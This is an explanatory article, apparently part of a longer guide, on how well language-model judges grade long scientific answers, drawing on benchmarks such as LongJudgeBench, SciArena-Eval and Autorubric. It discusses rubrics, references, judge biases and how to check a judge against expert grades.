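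Graders also can't tell which of two models is better if both easily beat a weak expert answer, and this will happen more often as models improve. To rank the models, graders need to compare the models' answers directly. The same test can include the expert's answer and, ideally, a second expert's, so that the models' win rates can be compared with the rate at which one expert beats another.

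## Language models as graders

Ranking several models against each other and against experts takes many judgments, and a model judge can supply them cheaply. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports spending $130 on 5,586 checks of whether a research report met a criterion, or about 2.3 cents each. In the OpenScholar test, an expert needed about five minutes for each comparison. A model judge with a fixed prompt also follows the same instructions for every answer and doesn't get tired. But it can be consistently wrong. If it overlooks missing challenges in one answer, it will probably do so in others, and grading more answers won't reveal the problem.

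### Four ways to set up a judge

Suppose a judge has to grade Answer A from the constructed battery example, which explains the technology well but names no challenges. Researchers can vary how much information they give the judge.

| The judge receives | What the judge does | Likely result for Answer A |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the answer only | Decides what a good answer should contain, compares A with that and gives a score | A high score if the judge doesn't think of the challenges |
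| Also a rubric | Looks for each of the eight expected points; a program adds up the marks | 5/8, with all three challenges marked as missing |
| Also a reference answer | Compares A with the expert's full answer, decides which differences matter and gives a score | Lower marks if the expert raised the challenges and the judge considers them important |
| A rubric and a reference answer | Looks for each expected point and uses the reference to check the facts | 5/8, minus any point that A gets wrong |

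Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, compared these four set-ups on LongJudgeBench, a benchmark of 1,944 grading tasks with texts averaging about 9,250 tokens (words or parts of words). They tested seven models, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of eight judges. For most tasks, accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge's preference matched the experts'. In one set of tasks, the judge instead decides whether the final answer to a problem is correct. The table gives the average accuracy of the eight judges.

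| What the judges graded | Answers only | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports, plain text | 54.8% | 70.8% | 62.7% | 70.3% |
| Research reports with tables and figures | 41.8% | 47.9% | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Computer science surveys: structure | 54.5% | 61.8% | 60.9% | 48.7% |
| Computer science surveys: content | 58.1% | 49.4% | 54.3% | 53.4% |
| Medical reviews: insight | 51.6% | 47.6% | 50.3% | 49.8% |
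| Whether a final answer is correct | 54.9% | 54.7% | 81.7% | 78.4% |
| Average | 52.6% | 55.4% | 58.7% | 57.9% |
| Average without the final-answer task | 52.2% | 55.5% | 54.1% | 53.7% |

The benchmark also includes creative writing, which the table omits because it has no suitable references.

Chen and colleagues report that references helped most on average. But about three-quarters of that gain comes from the final-answer task, in which the judge mainly checks whether two answers match. On the other tasks, which are closer to grading an explanation, rubrics did slightly better than references. Rubrics greatly improved accuracy on plain-text reports but lowered it on survey content and medical insight, so no set-up was best on every task. The best combination, the model Qwen3-Max with a reference, averaged 67.4%.

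When the experts prefer one of two texts, a judge that guessed would be right about half the time. Some scores are lower, partly because Chen and colleagues counted a judge as wrong if it scored two texts equally and the experts did not. They also counted refusals and texts too long for the judge as errors.

A judge can miss an omission in a long answer. In one example, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The response, about 12,000 tokens long, covered the software and its commands in detail but devoted only a few sentences to the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87.

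### How a reference can help or mislead

A reference gives the judge facts to check an answer against. Without one, the judge might accept the outdated claim that a hard ceramic keeps lithium from short-circuiting a battery. A reference that includes an example of lithium cracking a ceramic gives the judge a reason to mark that claim wrong.

A judge may also treat the reference as complete and penalize correct content that the expert left out, such as an accurate cost estimate. LongJudgeBench doesn't isolate this effect, but researchers could test for it by adding one true, well-sourced sentence about cost to a copy of an answer. The judge would then grade the original and the copy twice, once with the reference and once without it. If the added sentence lowers the score only when the judge has the reference, the reference is the likely cause.

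The prompt can reduce this problem by telling the judge to take marks off automatically only for claims the reference contradicts, not for claims it doesn't address.

### Agreement with researchers' votes

Zhao and colleagues used votes from their SciArena site to build SciArena-Eval, a test for judges of scientific answers. It has 2,000 pairs of answers, 500 from each of four broad areas, and excludes ties. Researchers preferred the answer labelled A in half of the pairs and B in the other half, so a judge that always chose A would score 50%. Each judge received the question and both answers, without a rubric or reference.

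OpenAI's o3 agreed with the researchers most often, 65.1% of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick least often, at 57.5%. Two experts agreed 82% of the time on a separate sample of SciArena votes. If experts agreed at the same rate here, o3's rate would be a little under halfway between chance and the experts' rate.

A judge that agrees with experts on 65% of questions can still rank models correctly if its errors are random, but it needs many more questions. Suppose experts prefer model X to model Y on 60% of questions. The judge would then choose X on 53% of them (0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35). X's lead over an even split shrinks from ten points to three, so detecting it takes about 11 times as many questions, or (10/3)². If the judge's errors are systematic, for example because it prefers longer answers, adding questions will not correct them.

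### Newer models aren't always better judges

On SciArena-Eval, the newer GPT-5 scored 63.2% with high reasoning effort and 60.6% with medium effort, both below o3's 65.1%. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 with high effort is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of progress. On LongJudgeBench, GPT-5.2 averaged 45% when it had only the answers, compared with 53% for Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, without reasoning. Turning on reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's average to 47%.

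Language models have also had difficulty judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark kept only judgments they were strongly confident in. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher.

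With 92 pairs, Fable 5's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the model may have done little better than guessing. Judging whether a proposal is worth pursuing also differs from judging whether an explanation is complete. But these results are a good reason to test a newer model before replacing a tested judge with it.

### When two judges disagree about the winner

Rao and Callison-Burch had two model judges grade the same reports from three systems that search the web. The reports answered 65 questions about AI research, for which experts had written 931 weighted criteria. The last column shows the scores published with the benchmark, which came from an older judge.

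| System | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Judge: Gemini 3 Flash | Judge: Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.692 | 0.810 | 0.693 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.620 | 0.771 | 0.703 |
| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 | 0.441 |

The two newer judges ranked the systems in the same order, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant only under Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.003, compared with 0.219 under Gemini 3 Flash). The estimated gaps, 0.073 and 0.039, have overlapping confidence intervals, so the results don't clearly conflict. Still, whether a study found a clear winner would have depended on which of the two judges it used. The older judge ranked OpenAI's system first.

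The two newer judges gave different verdicts on 21.5% of the individual checks (kappa 0.53). In three-quarters of these cases, Gemini 3 Flash marked the criterion as met and Sonnet 4.5 did not. Gemini's more lenient grading raised OpenAI's score by 0.15 but Grok's by only 0.04, so the effect doesn't cancel out when the systems are compared.

Among the types of criterion with many examples, disagreement was highest for critical analysis, such as assessing strengths and limitations, at 27.9%. Criteria with numerical thresholds had a higher rate, 36.7%, but from only 30 checks. Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keywords, and one criterion could belong to several types, so these rates are rough. They suggest that experts should check a judge most closely on limitations and challenges.

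### Tests with damaged answers

Researchers can also test a judge by damaging an answer and seeing whether its score falls. D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch (2025), in *YESciEval*, did this with answers that four open models had written from the abstracts of scientific papers. They made a subtle and an extreme change for each of nine criteria, including these four:

| Criterion | Subtle damage | Extreme damage |
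|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Add a sentence from another answer in the same field | Add a sentence of sports news |
| Completeness | Remove the last sentence | Remove the last sentence and add sports news |
| Cohesion | Swap the last two sentences | Shuffle all the sentences |
| Conciseness | Restate the last sentence | Restate every sentence |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, gave answers an average of more than 4 out of 5 for correctness even after the researchers had added sports news to them. Training it on ordinary graded answers raised its scores further, and reinforcement learning on damaged answers alone then made them too low. When the reinforcement learning used both ordinary and damaged answers, the model scored ordinary answers fairly high, subtly damaged ones around 3 and extremely damaged ones around 1.

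The trained judge clearly learned to notice the damage, but the researchers had also trained it to give those scores. They set the desired score at 1 for extreme damage and 3 or less for subtle damage, without asking people to grade the damaged answers. A person might reasonably score an accurate answer above 1 for correctness even if it contained one stray sentence about basketball.

The completeness test has a similar weakness because it removes the last sentence of an answer, which may be only a general summary. In one published example, that sentence is a claim that the studies improve understanding of the complex processes behind nitrogen fixation. A judge that ignores the loss of such a sentence has missed little. A better test would remove a specific expected point, such as the warning that lithium can short-circuit a solid-state battery.

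### How much detail the rubric needs

A rubric can let the judge give partial credit. *ResearchRubrics* compared three model judges with nine human graders on 303 reports, using two levels (satisfied or not) and three levels (satisfied, partly satisfied or not). Agreement, measured as macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict), was 0.72 to 0.76 with two levels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three.

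Part of the drop in agreement is expected because, if all verdicts were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.50 with two levels but only 0.33 with three. Even allowing for this, agreement was weaker with three levels. Partial credit didn't change the ranking of the three systems tested, so two levels seem the better default. If partial credit matters, experts can split a point into two items, one for mentioning the challenge and another for explaining it.

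Adding short examples to the criteria raised two-level agreement by one to three percentage points. Having a language model rewrite and expand the criteria lowered agreement by about 20 points. The researchers think the rewriting changed the meaning or emphasis of the experts' criteria.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested five ways of using a rubric:

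- give the judge the whole rubric in a single prompt
- have a model rewrite the rubric first
- ask about one item at a time and add up the results
- break the rubric into smaller, weighted criteria
- have software adjust the prompt to reduce errors on model-written practice answers

Four of these methods were used on 48 answers about biology techniques, which three biologists with doctorates had graded. The table shows how far, on average, each judge was from the experts' grade, as a percentage of the scale, so lower is better.

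| Judge | Whole rubric | Rewritten rubric | One item at a time | Adjusted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 12.9% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.9% | 14.6% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 19.2% | 13.6% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 18.4% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 25.8% | 15.5% | 25.1% |

The two larger models graded best with the whole rubric, while the three smaller ones did better with one item at a time. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance. The researchers also tried breaking the rubric into weighted criteria on other tasks. On student essays, this gave larger errors than the whole rubric for every judge.

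Dev and colleagues recommend the whole-rubric method as the default and report that it reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points. But they were comparing against weaker judge models that also received the whole rubric, so the reduction reflects a better model, not a better method. The table is more useful for choosing a method, and it suggests that elaborate prompting is rarely worth the extra effort with a capable judge.

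Three research assistants with at most introductory college biology had an average error of 18.7%. GPT-4.1 did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers estimate that it cost less than a thousandth as much as the assistants, which makes it a good substitute for non-expert graders on this task. However, the study tested no reasoning models, and Dev and colleagues still advise checking any judge against experts.

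### Position, length and self-preference

A judge has a position bias if it favours an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers can detect this by showing the judge each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini chose the same position both times, and so a different answer each time, for 78.7% of creative-writing pairs, compared with 10.6% for Kimi K2.6. On medical reviews, GPT-5.2 had the highest rate, 55.6%.

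A judge that chose at random would pick the same position twice in half of all pairs. GPT-5.2's result could therefore come mostly from random choice, while GPT-4o-mini's shows a strong dependence on position. Counting how often the judge chose the first answer would help to distinguish random choice from a preference for one position. If a verdict changes with the order, researchers should record the pair as a tie.

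Length bias is a judge's tendency to reward extra words that add nothing. To test for it, researchers can shorten the longer answer to match the other's length, without removing any of its points, and check whether the verdict changes. They can also pad an answer with restatements, as D'Souza and colleagues did. If the padded copy scores higher, the judge has a length bias.

A correlation between length and score isn't enough to show that a grader is biased toward longer answers. In *ResearchRubrics*, longer reports from Google's and OpenAI's systems tended to score somewhat higher (correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28), but they may have met more criteria. According to the paper, a test for bias would need to vary the length while keeping the information the same.

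Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour answers from itself or from other models by the same company. Researchers can check for it by having a judge from another company grade the same answers. Suppose company X's judge scores X's model 0.8 points higher than Y's, while Y's judge scores it only 0.2 points higher. At least one judge may be favouring its own company's model, but researchers need expert grades to tell which.

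In the *Autorubric* comparison, Google's judge gave Google's system a smaller lead over OpenAI's than Anthropic's judge did, so there was no sign of self-preference. D'Souza and colleagues also found no self-preference among their four models, all of which scored Qwen 2.5 72B's answers highest. Those answers may have been the best, or the models may share a bias. Using a judge from a different company can't reveal a shared bias, which is another reason to include expert grades.

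### Checking a judge against experts

To validate a judge, researchers can draw a random sample of the answers they want to grade, covering every model and type of question. The sample must exclude any answers they used to improve the judge's prompt. Two experts then use the judge's rubric to grade each answer independently, without knowing its source. Agreement between the experts shows how much agreement with the judge is realistic to expect.

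The comparison needs to cover each criterion separately. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on university students' chemistry answers that people had already graded. It matched the human verdict on 78.0% of 819 checks, and on 80.7% when the prompt included five graded examples for each criterion. In another run, which had an overall agreement of 81.0%, three criteria gave very different results:

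| Criterion | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A silicon atom's fifth electron feels a higher core charge | 96.9% | 0.93 |
| Elements combine to form compounds | 93.1% | 0.00 |
| Partly explains how potential energy relates to ionization energy | 15.6% | −0.39 |

The judge was reliable on the core charge. Kappa was zero for compounds only because nearly every student met the criterion, so the judge could have agreed with the human graders as often by always saying yes. On the partial explanation, the judge tended to give credit where the human graders had not, a problem researchers could not have identified from the overall figure. They could rewrite that criterion or leave it to experts.

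An expert-graded sample can also correct a judge that is too generous. Suppose that a judge gives 1,000 answers an average coverage of 0.70. Experts grade a random 100 of them and give an average of 0.58, where the judge gave 0.68. The corrected estimate is

0.70 + (0.58 − 0.68) = 0.60

If the expert and judge scores each have a standard deviation of 0.30, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error is about 0.02, compared with 0.03 using the 100 expert grades alone. The judge's grades therefore make the estimate more precise even though the judge is biased. Researchers should calculate the correction separately for each model, because a judge can be more generous to one model than to another, as Gemini 3 Flash was. They also need a new sample whenever they change the judge, its prompt or the kind of answer it grades.
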